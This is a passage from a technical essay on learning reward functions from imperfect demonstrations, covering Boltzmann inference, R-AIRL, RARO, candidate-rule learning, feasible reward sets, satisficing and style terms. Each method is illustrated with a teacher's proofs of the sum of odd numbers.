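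Whether the teacher's habit counts as irrational depends on the list of candidate rewards. Chan and colleagues call a demonstrator irrational if there is at least one reward on the list for which the demonstrator would behave suboptimally if it were the true reward. If correctness is the only candidate, the teacher is never suboptimal. If the list also includes a reward for correct proofs by induction, and she would still telescope in 80% of classes if that were her true reward, she is irrational by this definition.

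By the same measure, the Boltzmann observer does badly with her record. If the observer starts by giving equal probability to the correctness-only reward, which is the true one, and to the reward that best fits her frequencies, the log loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. After 100 classes, the observer considers the true reward about 10²¹ times less probable than its rival, and the log loss is about 48.6, so, as in the simulations, the observer does worse with the data than without it.

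Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly correct model often does much better than the Boltzmann assumption. An observer usually still did better with the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or after confusing two kinds of short-sightedness. A rough model of the teacher's habits can help in the same way. Suppose the three proofs come to the teacher's mind 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the observer guesses 70%, 20% and 10%. Correcting for this guess reduces the false gap between telescoping and induction from 1.67 to 0.42, and between telescoping and pairing from 2.77 to 0.83. But the observer needs some source for the guess other than the proofs themselves.

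### Expert text and good reasoning

The problem takes a different form in experiments with language models, because the reward is usually learned by comparing an expert's texts with the model's own. Fanconi and colleagues do this with a method called R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning). A second network, the critic, estimates the probability D that a text came from the expert. The reward is ln(D/(1 − D)), which is 0 when D = 0.5 and about 2.20 when D = 0.9. The model writes eight attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable. The critic then trains on the new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

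Fanconi and colleagues warn that the critic learns to recognise style if the labels depend only on the author, and a calculation with the teacher's habits supports this. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, an ideal critic's reward for a text is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the good examples to its frequency among the bad ones. Suppose the task is to sum the first n odd numbers. The expert is the teacher, who uses telescoping 80% of the time and induction 15%, while the model uses each of the three methods a third of the time. If the critic can recognise only the method, telescoping earns ln(0.80/0.333) ≈ 0.88 and induction earns ln(0.15/0.333) ≈ −0.80. The gap is 1.67, the same as in the Boltzmann inference.

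R-AIRL instead labels the model's texts good or bad by whether their answers match the expert's, and adds corrupted expert texts to the bad examples. To corrupt an arithmetic solution, the researchers flip signs, alter numbers, or swap the final answer with an intermediate result. For multiple-choice questions, they ask ChatGPT to write plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option.

The table shows how these changes would affect the ideal critic's rewards, assuming that the good examples are half expert texts and half correct texts by the model, and that the three methods are equally common among the model's correct texts and among its incorrect ones. In the last row, corrupted expert texts make up half of the bad examples.

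| How the examples are labelled | Induction relative to telescoping | Pairing relative to telescoping |
|---|---|---|
| By author | −1.67 | −2.77 |
| By agreement with the expert's answer | −0.85 | −1.08 |
| By agreement, with corrupted expert texts added | 0 | 0 |

The corrupted texts matter because they contain the teacher's habits too, so those habits cancel when the good and bad examples are compared, though exactly only under these assumptions. If 60% of the model's incorrect texts used pairing and 20% used each of the other methods, pairing would again score about 0.65 below telescoping. A correct pairing solution would still receive a lower reward, but because of the model's own weaknesses rather than the teacher's preferences.

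### Accuracy after training on the learned reward

Fanconi and colleagues tested R-AIRL on three sets of questions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems with solutions written by people. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, with up to ten options per question, and MedReason draws on medical examinations. Language models wrote the demonstrations for both. The critic could score the text at three densities: only at the end (sparse), at every fifteenth token (interval), or at every token (dense). The table gives the percentage of test questions each trained model answered correctly. The last column shows results from training with an external check of the final answer.

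| Questions | Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
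| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings if one takes the best reward density for each. Choosing the best density makes the margins look larger, but the sparse reward alone also wins in seven. The gains on GSM8K are clear, at about 14 to 16 points. In the four wins outside GSM8K, the best density gains at most 2.5 points over SFT, and the 95% intervals of the two methods overlap in all four.

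The dense reward beats SFT in only four settings, and with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K it cuts accuracy to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. The labels may also contribute. If an expert solution of 100 tokens appears once intact and once with an error at token 60, the first 59 tokens are identical in both copies but are labeled good in one and bad in the other, so the best the critic can do is output D = 0.5 for them.

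The last column is higher than every learned reward in all nine settings. This matters for the comparison with SFT because R-AIRL also uses final answers. In these datasets the expert's answer is the accepted one, so checking whether the model's answer matches it also checks whether the model is correct. Fanconi and colleagues also used accuracy on validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep. The experiments therefore do not show that a critic learned correctness from the expert's reasoning. Someone with the same demonstrations could have rewarded matching answers directly and would probably have obtained a more accurate model.

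A learned reward is still useful when there is no reference answer to compare against, such as when selecting among a trained model's own attempts. All the candidates then come from one model, so a critic's ability to tell expert and model apart doesn't help with the selection. Choosing the best of 16 attempts by the learned reward raised accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the model that dense training had damaged. The sparse version of the same model rose from 85.8% to 88.8%.

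One of these tests is directly relevant to whether log-probabilities can serve as rewards. Fanconi and colleagues took 16 GSM8K attempts per problem from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which was correct 70.1% of the time. Choosing the attempt with the highest log-probability raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while choosing with the learned sparse reward raised it by 11.3. Taking the most common answer, which needs no reward, raised it by 15.6, and weighting those votes by the reward raised it by 16.4. In this test, a solution's probability under the fine-tuned model was a poor guide to its correctness.

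The dense reward can also help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens. The drop fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, 36 to 54 percentage points above chance. The inserted errors were altered numbers and operators, much like the errors in the critic's training examples, so the test is weak evidence that the reward can find subtler flaws such as an unjustified inference.

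### Measurements of style in the reward

Fanconi and colleagues tested their claim about style on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. When they labelled texts by author, the trained model solved 31% of the problems. Labelling by answer agreement instead raised this to 56%, and adding corrupted expert texts kept accuracy between 56% and 58%.

The corrupted texts had more effect on the reward itself. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one scored higher 62% of the time with labels by author, 77% with answer agreement and up to 85% with corruptions, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 and then to 0.54. With the full set of corruptions, the correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

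This directly measures a surface feature in a learned reasoning reward, and it agrees with the calculation for the ideal critic, in which corrupted expert texts remove what is left of the habit. It is a plausible inference, but still an inference, that the critic was using style. Labels by author still contain information about correctness, because nearly all of the expert's texts are correct and many of the model's are not. Even with those labels, a critic that ignored style and could recognise errors would rank correct solutions higher. The observed 62% suggests that the critic used an easier way to distinguish the expert's texts from the model's.

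The evidence covers one small model on one set of problems and concerns format, a small part of style. Fanconi and colleagues did not compare the rewards for correct solutions that use different methods. A critic whose scores don't depend on layout could still score the expert's habitual method higher.

The remedy also requires that different attempts can reach different final answers. Suppose the task is to prove the odd-number theorem instead of finding the sum. Every attempt ends with the same conclusion as the expert's proof, so even "True, because squares are neat" would count as a good example. The corrupted expert proofs would still train the critic to detect flipped signs, but nothing would train it to penalize a missing argument. Checking each proof with Lean would solve this, but R-AIRL was designed to avoid needing an external verifier. For programs, running the attempt and the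 expert's program on the same inputs could replace comparing final answers.

### A critic that can declare a tie

In RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a method from Cai and colleagues, one language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer beside the expert's, in an order that does not reveal who wrote which, and picks one or declares a tie. On mathematical tasks, the critic's reward is 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's. The policy's reward is 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

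Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a version of Countdown with a target of 24, on the mathematics collection DeepMath, and on poetry. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 54.4% of the Countdown puzzles, compared with 40.7% after SFT and 57.7% after training with a verifier. On DeepMath, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO, 49.3% with the best other method that uses no verifier, and 66.2% with a verifier. In poetry, with GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's poem beat the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT.

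For DeepMath, Cai and colleagues discarded the dataset's written solutions, so the critic saw only final answers. The result therefore does not show how a critic would treat different derivations. In one of their examples, the critic compares two values for an integral, computes the integral and chooses the correct value. Style can have little effect on such a comparison. RARO shows that a model can learn to check answers without a verifier, which is useful but does not involve ranking correct derivations.

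Countdown allows several correct answers, since different expressions can equal 24. A competing method that rewarded the model's reasoning by how probable it made the expert's answer solved only 2.2% of the puzzles. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities were too uninformative to learn from. Another possible reason is that the reward gives no credit for reasoning that leads to a different correct expression.

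### What a tie means

After about 150 training steps, the critic's verdict was a tie around 70% of the time. Removing the tie option cut the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 38.6%. This is weak evidence for Cai and colleagues' claim that the option is crucial. Each accuracy has a reported standard deviation of 1.9 points, estimated by resampling the test questions. If the two errors were independent, the 2.7-point difference would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points too. The difference is about 17 of the 635 test problems, and resampling does not capture how much results vary between training runs.

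Cai and colleagues describe a tie both as a verdict of equal quality and as the critic's response when it is unsure. The rewards fit the second description better. A critic that picks the expert's answer with probability p earns p on average by guessing, so declaring a tie earns more only when p is below 0.55. For poetry, a tie earns 0.5, which is never more than the better guess earns on average. In mathematics, the critic is told to judge which answer is correct, but it is rewarded for identifying the expert's.

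When the policy gives exactly the expert's answer, both explanations apply, because the answers are equally good and indistinguishable. This probably accounts for many of the ties, but not all. The smallest model was correct on about 41% of the test problems. If its accuracy in training was similar, well over a quarter of all verdicts were ties between different answers. Two ablations also point to uncertainty. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, whatever the quality of the answers. When they stopped showing it older answers, its training became unstable and the critic again ended up declaring ties.

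A tie option can make the reward less noisy, even if it only expresses uncertainty. Without it, a policy that matches the expert exactly earns 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. With a tie option, that policy earns a steady 0.6 and a recognisably wrong answer earns 0, so their order is the same on average.

For full derivations, however, a tie option with these rewards would not protect an unusual method. Suppose the teacher telescopes 80% of the time and uses induction 15% of the time, while the policy uses each method equally often. If the critic sees a correct telescoping proof and a correct induction, one from each of them, the telescoping proof is the teacher's with probability 0.80/0.95 ≈ 84%. The critic earns 0.84 on average by naming that proof and 0.55 by declaring a tie, so it would name the telescoping proof. The policy would then earn nothing if it had written the induction,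 and the full reward if it had telescoped and the teacher had used induction. Raising the critic's reward for a tie above 0.84 would prevent this, but the critic would then declare a tie whenever it put the probability that an answer was wrong below 84%.

The best evidence that the RARO critic learned about correctness comes from a tournament in which it compared the policy's answers with one another. The tournament included no expert answers, so the critic could not succeed by recognising the expert. With 16 answers per problem, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest. In poetry, a similar tournament left the largest model's win rate at 25.0%. Cai and colleagues also report that they could not extract a stable set of criteria from the critic's written judgements, and that the critic may prefer very different answers at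 different points in training.

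## Learning without assuming a best derivation

A critic rewarded for identifying the expert's answer can give a correct proof a low score just because the expert would have written a different one. To avoid having to decide which derivation is best, an observer can model only correctness, keep every reward function consistent with the demonstrations, aim for an acceptable derivation, or represent each demonstrator's style with a separate term.

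### Candidate rules for correctness

A learner that only has to write correct proofs doesn't need to know why the teacher uses telescoping in 80 of 100 classes. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward is on a known, finite list R, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. If rewards are 0 or 1, each entry on the list is a rule that determines which answers are correct.

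Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited class. Maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the demonstrated texts most probable, then works well. But the class has to be small, and a class that covers every teacher's possible habits is enormous.

Joshi and colleagues show how maximum likelihood can fail with only two rules and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the strict rule only 0 is correct, and under the lenient rule both are. The strict rule is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0, which fits both rules. A maximum-likelihood learner that considers every policy permitted by either rule will repeat the demonstrated answers on questions it has seen. The likelihood doesn't depend on how the learner answers new questions, so on those it may follow the lenient rule and answer 1. If nearly all test questions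 are new, its accuracy can be close to zero however many demonstrations it had.

A real language model trained only on examples with the answer 0 would almost certainly output 0 again. It would succeed because of how the network generalises between questions, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem shows only that high likelihood doesn't guarantee correct answers.

One possible repair is to give each rule a single policy that chooses evenly among the answers the rule permits. This works in the example, because the strict rule gives the answer 0 a probability of 1 and the lenient rule gives it 1/2. Joshi and colleagues prove that it fails in other cases. Suppose the true rule permits 101 texts, a false rule permits 100, and the only text both permit is the one the demonstrator always writes. That text has probability 1/101 under the true rule and 1/100 under the false one, so maximum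 likelihood selects the false rule and the learner is right 1% of the time. After 1,000 demonstrations, the false rule is about 21,000 times more likely. This is a form of the duplicates problem, since the true rule is less likely only because it permits more texts.

Their own algorithm starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. For each problem, it does the following:

1. The learner writes the text with the most votes, where each rule votes with its full weight for every text it permits.
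2. The demonstrator shows a correct text.
3. Any rule that forbids the demonstrated text drops to weight 0.
4. Any rule that permits the demonstrated text but forbids the learner's text doubles its weight.

Nobody tells the learner whether its own text was correct.

With the strict and lenient rules, the answer 0 gets two votes and the answer 1 gets one. The learner answers 0, the demonstrator shows 0, and no weight changes. The learner keeps answering 0 and never makes a mistake, although it never identifies the true rule.

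The doubling matters when the learner makes mistakes. Suppose the task is to prove the odd-number theorem, and the learner can write either the four-line telescoping proof or a one-line text: "1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and so on, so the sum is n²". There are four candidate rules, and the first is true.

| Rule: a text is correct if it … | Permits the one-line text | Permits the telescoping proof | Weight before | Weight after |
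|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a complete proof | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| contains a numerical example | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| has at most two lines | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| ends with the right formula | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The one-line text wins by three votes to two, so the learner makes a mistake. The teacher then shows the telescoping proof, and the weights change as in the last column. Next time, the telescoping proof wins by three to one. The rule about the right formula remains, but it does no harm because a complete proof also satisfies it.

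Joshi and colleagues prove that this algorithm makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of rules. The total weight never grows. Doubling adds the weight of the rules that permit the demonstrated text but not the learner's, and step 3 removes at least the weight of those that permit the learner's text but not the demonstrated one. The learner's text had at least as many votes as the demonstrated text, so step 3 removes at least as much as doubling adds. In the table, it removes 2 and doubling adds 1. The true rule permits every demonstration, so its weight never drops to 0, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the total. The total started at |R|, so M ≤ log₂|R|.

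With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A majority vote among the surviving rules, without doubling, can make more than 500 mistakes on some lists of this size. If the learner may submit three texts and only one has to be correct, a variant of the algorithm reduces the limit to 5.

To turn this into a guarantee about new problems, Joshi and colleagues save the learner's policy at every round and pick one at random for each new problem. If all m demonstrations are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate is at most

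(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

With 1,024 rules and δ = 0.05, the error rate stays below 1.6% after 10,000 demonstrations (using natural logarithms). The number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε grows as log|R|/ε, but it can grow as log|R|/ε² if the demonstrator makes mistakes. If the demonstrator is wrong 5% of the time, the same 10,000 demonstrations guarantee only that the learner's accuracy is at most about 11 percentage points below the demonstrator's. Neither guarantee depends on how many correct texts a problem has or how often the demonstrator uses each one.

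When demonstrations can be mistaken, the update must also be gentler, because multiplying a weight by 0 would let a single false proof eliminate the true rule. The general algorithm instead multiplies weights by factors such as 1/2 and 3/2, rather than 0 and 2.

The guarantees are theoretical, and Joshi and colleagues report no experiments. A direct implementation would need a weight for every rule, and a neural network with ten 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2³²⁰ rules. The researchers hope for practical approximations but do not say which list of rewards to use for a language model.

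The algorithm also doesn't recover the reward. The weighted vote hedges between the remaining rules, and Joshi and colleagues stress that it need not resemble the true one. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct proofs, but someone who hoped to learn from the teacher what makes a proof correct gets only the list of candidate rules they wrote at the start, with some eliminated.

### Sets of rewards and declared suboptimality

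A feasible reward set also works by elimination, but without votes. Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), start with an optimal expert and add others whose performance is worse by at most a known amount, ξ. In their simplest example, the optimal expert chooses action A₁, a second expert chooses A₂, and both actions have rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice implies only that A₁'s reward is at least as high as A₂'s. If the second expert is within ξ = 0.5 of optimal, A₁'s reward also can't exceed A₂'s by more than 0.5, which shrinks the feasible set from 1/2 to 3/8 of all possible pairs of rewards.

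For proofs, A₁ could be telescoping and A₂ pairing. If a good colleague uses pairing, that is evidence that pairing isn't much worse than telescoping. The optimal expert's proofs alone could never establish this. A colleague who always writes the same proofs as the expert adds no information.

The difficulty is to find ξ. Poiani and colleagues give three ways to calculate it without knowing the reward. One covers experts who act in environments with different dynamics, which doesn't apply to writing because adding a token has the same effect for everyone. Another covers an expert who is optimal for the same reward but has a discount factor of γ′ instead of γ:

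ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.98, the bound is 100, which is also the maximum possible reward with γ = 0.99, so it rules out nothing. The remaining bound requires the two experts to choose their next steps with similar probabilities in every state. A writer who uses telescoping and one who uses pairing have almost completely different probabilities where their proofs diverge, so this bound rules out nothing either.

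Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal expert. They use a declared limit ε on each demonstrator's suboptimality and keep the rewards that satisfy all the limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it exactly when the set contains a reward under which the new demonstrator would fall short of optimal by more than its declared limit. They prove that a group of poor demonstrators can be enough to recover approximately the right set, provided that their combined strengths cover enough of the task.

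Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of optimal under the reward each method inferred, where zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The shortfall for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses the Boltzmann model, barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The Boltzmann model assigns high reward to frequent behavior, and nearly all the demonstrators missed any given portal.

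A second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that required a chain of calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and wrote false calls for the others. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked the right chain above a slightly wrong one 75.2% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3% across the different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the approach can combine partial skills, but the test only compared right chains with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the method would rank two correct derivations.

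Suppose each of the teacher's three methods is a single text with a reward between 0 and 1. She telescopes 80% of the time, uses induction 15% and pairs 5%, and all her proofs are correct. If someone declares that her average reward is at most ε below that of the best text, then a proof that makes up a share p of her record can have a reward at most ε/p below the best. With ε = 0, all three proofs must have the same reward. With ε = 0.05, the reward for induction can be up to 0.33 below the best, and the reward for pairing can be up to 1 below, which allows it a reward of 0.

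So with a margin, the teacher's habits can affect the reward again, although the feasible set implies only that pairing might be bad. Kim and colleagues choose the reward from this set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, such as the model before training. Suppose the baseline writes each of the three proofs 30% of the time and "True, because squares are neat" the remaining 10%. With ε = 0, this rule selects a reward of 1 for each proof and 0 for the nonsense, which is the correctness-only reward. With ε = 0.05, it selects 1 for telescoping, 1 for induction and 0 for pairing. The baseline pairs more often than the teacher does, so giving pairing a low reward increases the teacher's advantage, and the margin is just large enough to allow it.

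More demonstrators would help. If a colleague pairs 80% of the time and has the same declared limit of 0.05, pairing can be at most 0.0625 below the best. One such colleague is enough to establish this bound, whereas in the pooled Boltzmann record one colleague's habit has to outweigh everyone else's.

The best number to declare is the demonstrator's actual error rate. Declaring too high a rate may cause correct but rare proofs to lose their reward, while declaring too low a rate excludes the true reward from the set, as ε = 0 would for a teacher with one false proof in 100. Finding the actual rate requires marking the proofs. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting with mild values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation problems. For derivations, measuring that performance would again require someone or something that can recognise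 a correct proof.

The limit also has to suit the scale of the rewards, which add up to 1 in Kim and colleagues' theory. Suppose a problem has a million false texts, and a perverse reward gives each of them a millionth. A demonstrator who never writes a false text then scores only a millionth below the best possible, so a limit of 0.05 would leave the perverse reward in the set.

### Acceptable instead of near-optimal

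The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people facing hard decisions often look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, which is called *satisficing*. The idea suits written proofs because a marker who gives full credit to any complete proof is applying a threshold.

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) define behaviour as acceptable if its cost is below the demonstrator's threshold. It may have to meet several thresholds at once, some for the whole behaviour and some for parts of it. The thresholds may also change between demonstrations, for example because the demonstrator is tired. Shah and colleagues don't try to infer them. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, where more of any feature is worse, and that the demonstrator's own behaviour was acceptable. Any behaviour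 that is at least as good on every feature must then be acceptable too, whatever the weights and thresholds are, so the learner tries to dominate the demonstration, in the earlier sense.

Their method, MinSubFI, trains a policy to reduce its *subdominance*, which measures how far it is from beating a demonstration by a margin on every feature:

Σₖ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstrator)) + 1)

Here fₖ is the amount of feature k, and 1/αₖ is the required margin. Suppose the features are the number of lines and the number of unexplained steps, with both α equal to 1. The teacher's telescoping proof has four lines and two unexplained steps, and the learner's proof has six lines and one unexplained step. Length contributes 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 and unexplained steps contribute 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the subdominance is 3. A three-line proof with one unexplained step would reduce it to zero. Poor demonstrations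 soon stop contributing because they are easy to beat on every feature, so the learner concentrates on the good ones without a model of the demonstrator's errors.

Shah and colleagues tested MinSubFI on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with 100 demonstrations of mixed quality for each. They measured how often the learner matched or beat a demonstration on every feature, divided by how often one demonstration did so against another. A value above 1 means the learner did this more often than the demonstrations did against each other. The table compares the version of MinSubFI that practises in the simulator with behavioural cloning and with GAIL, which trains the learner until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The last two columns give the average task score.

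| Task | Cloning, relative acceptability | GAIL, relative acceptability | MinSubFI, relative acceptability | Demonstrations, score | MinSubFI, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.19 | 2.24 | 2.64 | 116 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 113 | 268 |
| Hopper | 0.00 | 6.40 | 1.63 | 858 | 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.00 | 3.99 | 1.93 | 686 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 8.73 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 891 | 1,688 |

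MinSubFI is the most consistent of the three, with values above 1 on all five tasks, but cloning or GAIL has the highest value on three of them. With human demonstrations of the lunar lander, this version scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the people and negative scores for all the competing methods. The method can therefore learn from imperfect people, but perhaps not reliably, because the other versions of MinSubFI scored much worse there, from −487 to 6, and each result is an average of only three training runs.

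None of these tasks involves writing, and the features would be harder to choose for derivations. A derivation that beats the demonstration on every feature is sure to be acceptable, but others may be acceptable too. Suppose, as before, that the telescoping, induction and pairing proofs have four, six and eight lines. A learner's pairing proof is then four lines longer than the teacher's usual one, so training would push the learner towards telescoping even if the teacher would accept eight lines.

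Leaving out length would solve this problem, and adding the number of errors would make the features more relevant, but somebody has to count the errors. Shah and colleagues also learned features from judgements of whether demonstrations were acceptable. This removes the need to write a list of features, but it directly requires the outside judgement that the list was meant to express.

### A separate term for style

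None of these approaches explains why the teacher telescopes so often. An observer who keeps the Boltzmann model can try to explain it by splitting each demonstrator's reward into a shared part and a personal one:

reward for demonstrator k = R(x,y) + Sₖ(x,y)

R is the task reward, shared by all demonstrators, and Sₖ is demonstrator k's personal preference. *Joint goal and strategy inference across heterogeneous demonstrators via reward network distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method of this kind for robots that learn from people with different strategies.

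The split works well when people's habits differ. For example, the teacher's shares for telescoping, induction and pairing are 80/15/5, and her two colleagues' shares are 5/80/15 and 15/5/80. If the observer uses β = 1 and requires the personal terms for each proof to average zero over the three people, the task reward is the same for all three proofs. The teacher's personal terms are 1.48 for telescoping, −0.19 for induction and −1.29 for pairing, so her habit is captured in her personal terms and not in the task reward.

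With the two people from the same background in place of the colleagues, the shares are 70/25/5 and 60/20/20. The same calculation then puts the task reward for induction 1.27 below that for telescoping, and the reward for pairing 2.17 below. Because all three people prefer telescoping, the model treats the preference as part of the task.

No amount of data could correct this, because adding any function h(x,y) to the task reward and subtracting it from every personal term leaves each person's total reward, and so the model's predictions about their behaviour, unchanged. Requiring the personal terms to average zero selects one of these equivalent splits, and it always assigns what people have in common to the task reward. That includes any habit that every demonstrator learned from the same textbook. It also includes the effect of duplicates, because when a method has more wordings, each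 text is rarer for every writer.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model persistent habits without a personal reward. The ordinary Boltzmann model treats each choice as a fresh one. In their example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. The person takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows the reward, the ordinary model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because past choices have no influence on its predictions. Laidlaw and Dragan instead suppose that the person chooses a whole policy once, with a probability that rises with its expected reward J(π):

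P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

This formula multiplies a starting distribution over policies, and that distribution can favour policies that nearly always make the same choice. After the person has taken route A for four days, policies that take route A are the most plausible, so the model predicts route A again.

The idea greatly changes what we can infer from the teacher's record. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, her 100 proofs favour the reward inferred from her frequencies over the correctness-only reward by a factor of about 10²¹. Suppose instead that she chose a policy once, that J is her average reward per proof, and that β = 1. With a starting distribution like the one in Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, the same record favours the inferred reward by a factor of only about 2. This is much more sensible, since a hundred proofs from one habit now count for roughly as much as one choice.

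The shared-habit problem also arises with a larger group. If 50 teachers have the same record and the observer treats their policies as independent choices, the factor of 2 becomes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If the teachers all copied one textbook, their policies are closer to a single choice, but the observer can't account for this without knowing about the textbook.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The new model predicted them almost as well as a model trained on other people's games, and it adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes, for example by learning to predict a mistake that a player kept making. This is strong evidence that persistent habits matter for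 prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan took the reward as known, though, and left inferring it to future work. They also assume that people are close to optimal most of the time.

Some departures from the best choice come from limited computation rather than habit. A *latent inference budget* models this limit as the number of steps a demonstrator searches before stopping. The observer does not see this number and infers it from behaviour. Suppose a student tests whether numbers are prime by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and gives up after ten primes. She finds any prime factor up to 29 but wrongly calls 8051 prime, because its smallest prime factor is 83. A Boltzmann observer might conclude that she cares little about being right. An observer who infers a budget of ten divisions can explain why she is reliable on some numbers and always wrong on others.

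A budget can also explain why a teacher chooses one correct proof over another. If she tries telescoping first and stops at the first method that works, she will telescope whenever she can, even without preferring it. But a teacher with the same budget who tries induction first would produce different proofs. So the observer also has to know the order in which the teacher tries the methods, which is the habit itself.

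### The odd-number theorem under each approach

A good test of each approach is how it treats texts that the teacher never wrote, such as the correct proof that starts from the known formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, or "True, because squares are neat". The table shows how each approach treats these texts and pairing, which she used in 5 classes out of 100. The entries follow from the worked examples above, not from experiments.

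| Approach | Pairing | The unseen proof and the nonsense | Outside judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | Correct, since one pairing proof eliminates every rule against it | The proof gets more votes if the list includes a rule that requires a complete proof | A list that contains the true rule |
| Feasible reward set | Reward 1 with a margin of 0, reward 0 with a margin of 0.05 | Both get reward 0 if the baseline sometimes writes them | The demonstrator's error rate |
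| Acceptability | Too long, unless the features omit length | Each has one unexplained step | Which steps a writer may leave unexplained |
| Shared and personal rewards | Equal to telescoping only if other people's habits balance the teacher's | Both rank far below telescoping if nobody writes either | Which texts share a method, and which habits are independent |

The third row describes a real difficulty. The unseen proof relies on a formula that the reader already knows, while the nonsense relies on the theorem itself. Counting gaps doesn't distinguish them, so a marker has to know which results a student may take for granted. The rule about complete proofs similarly depends on what counts as complete.

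The last row requires judging whether two proofs use the same method, as well as whether each is correct. If every wording has its own personal term, the model can account for a preference for the word "hence" but not for a preference for telescoping. Identifying the same habit in two different proofs requires a measure of which texts share a method, as in LESS.

Where a program such as Lean can check the proofs, it removes much of the need for outside judgement. It can replace the list of rules, measure each demonstrator's error rate, and reject an argument with a gap, much as answer agreement separated right solutions from wrong ones in R-AIRL. It can't decide whether two correct proofs use the same method. But if the observer fixes the task reward at correctness, the personal terms no longer compete with it and describe only how each person writes. Those terms could still be worth learning,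 for example to produce proofs in a form that a particular class already knows how to read.
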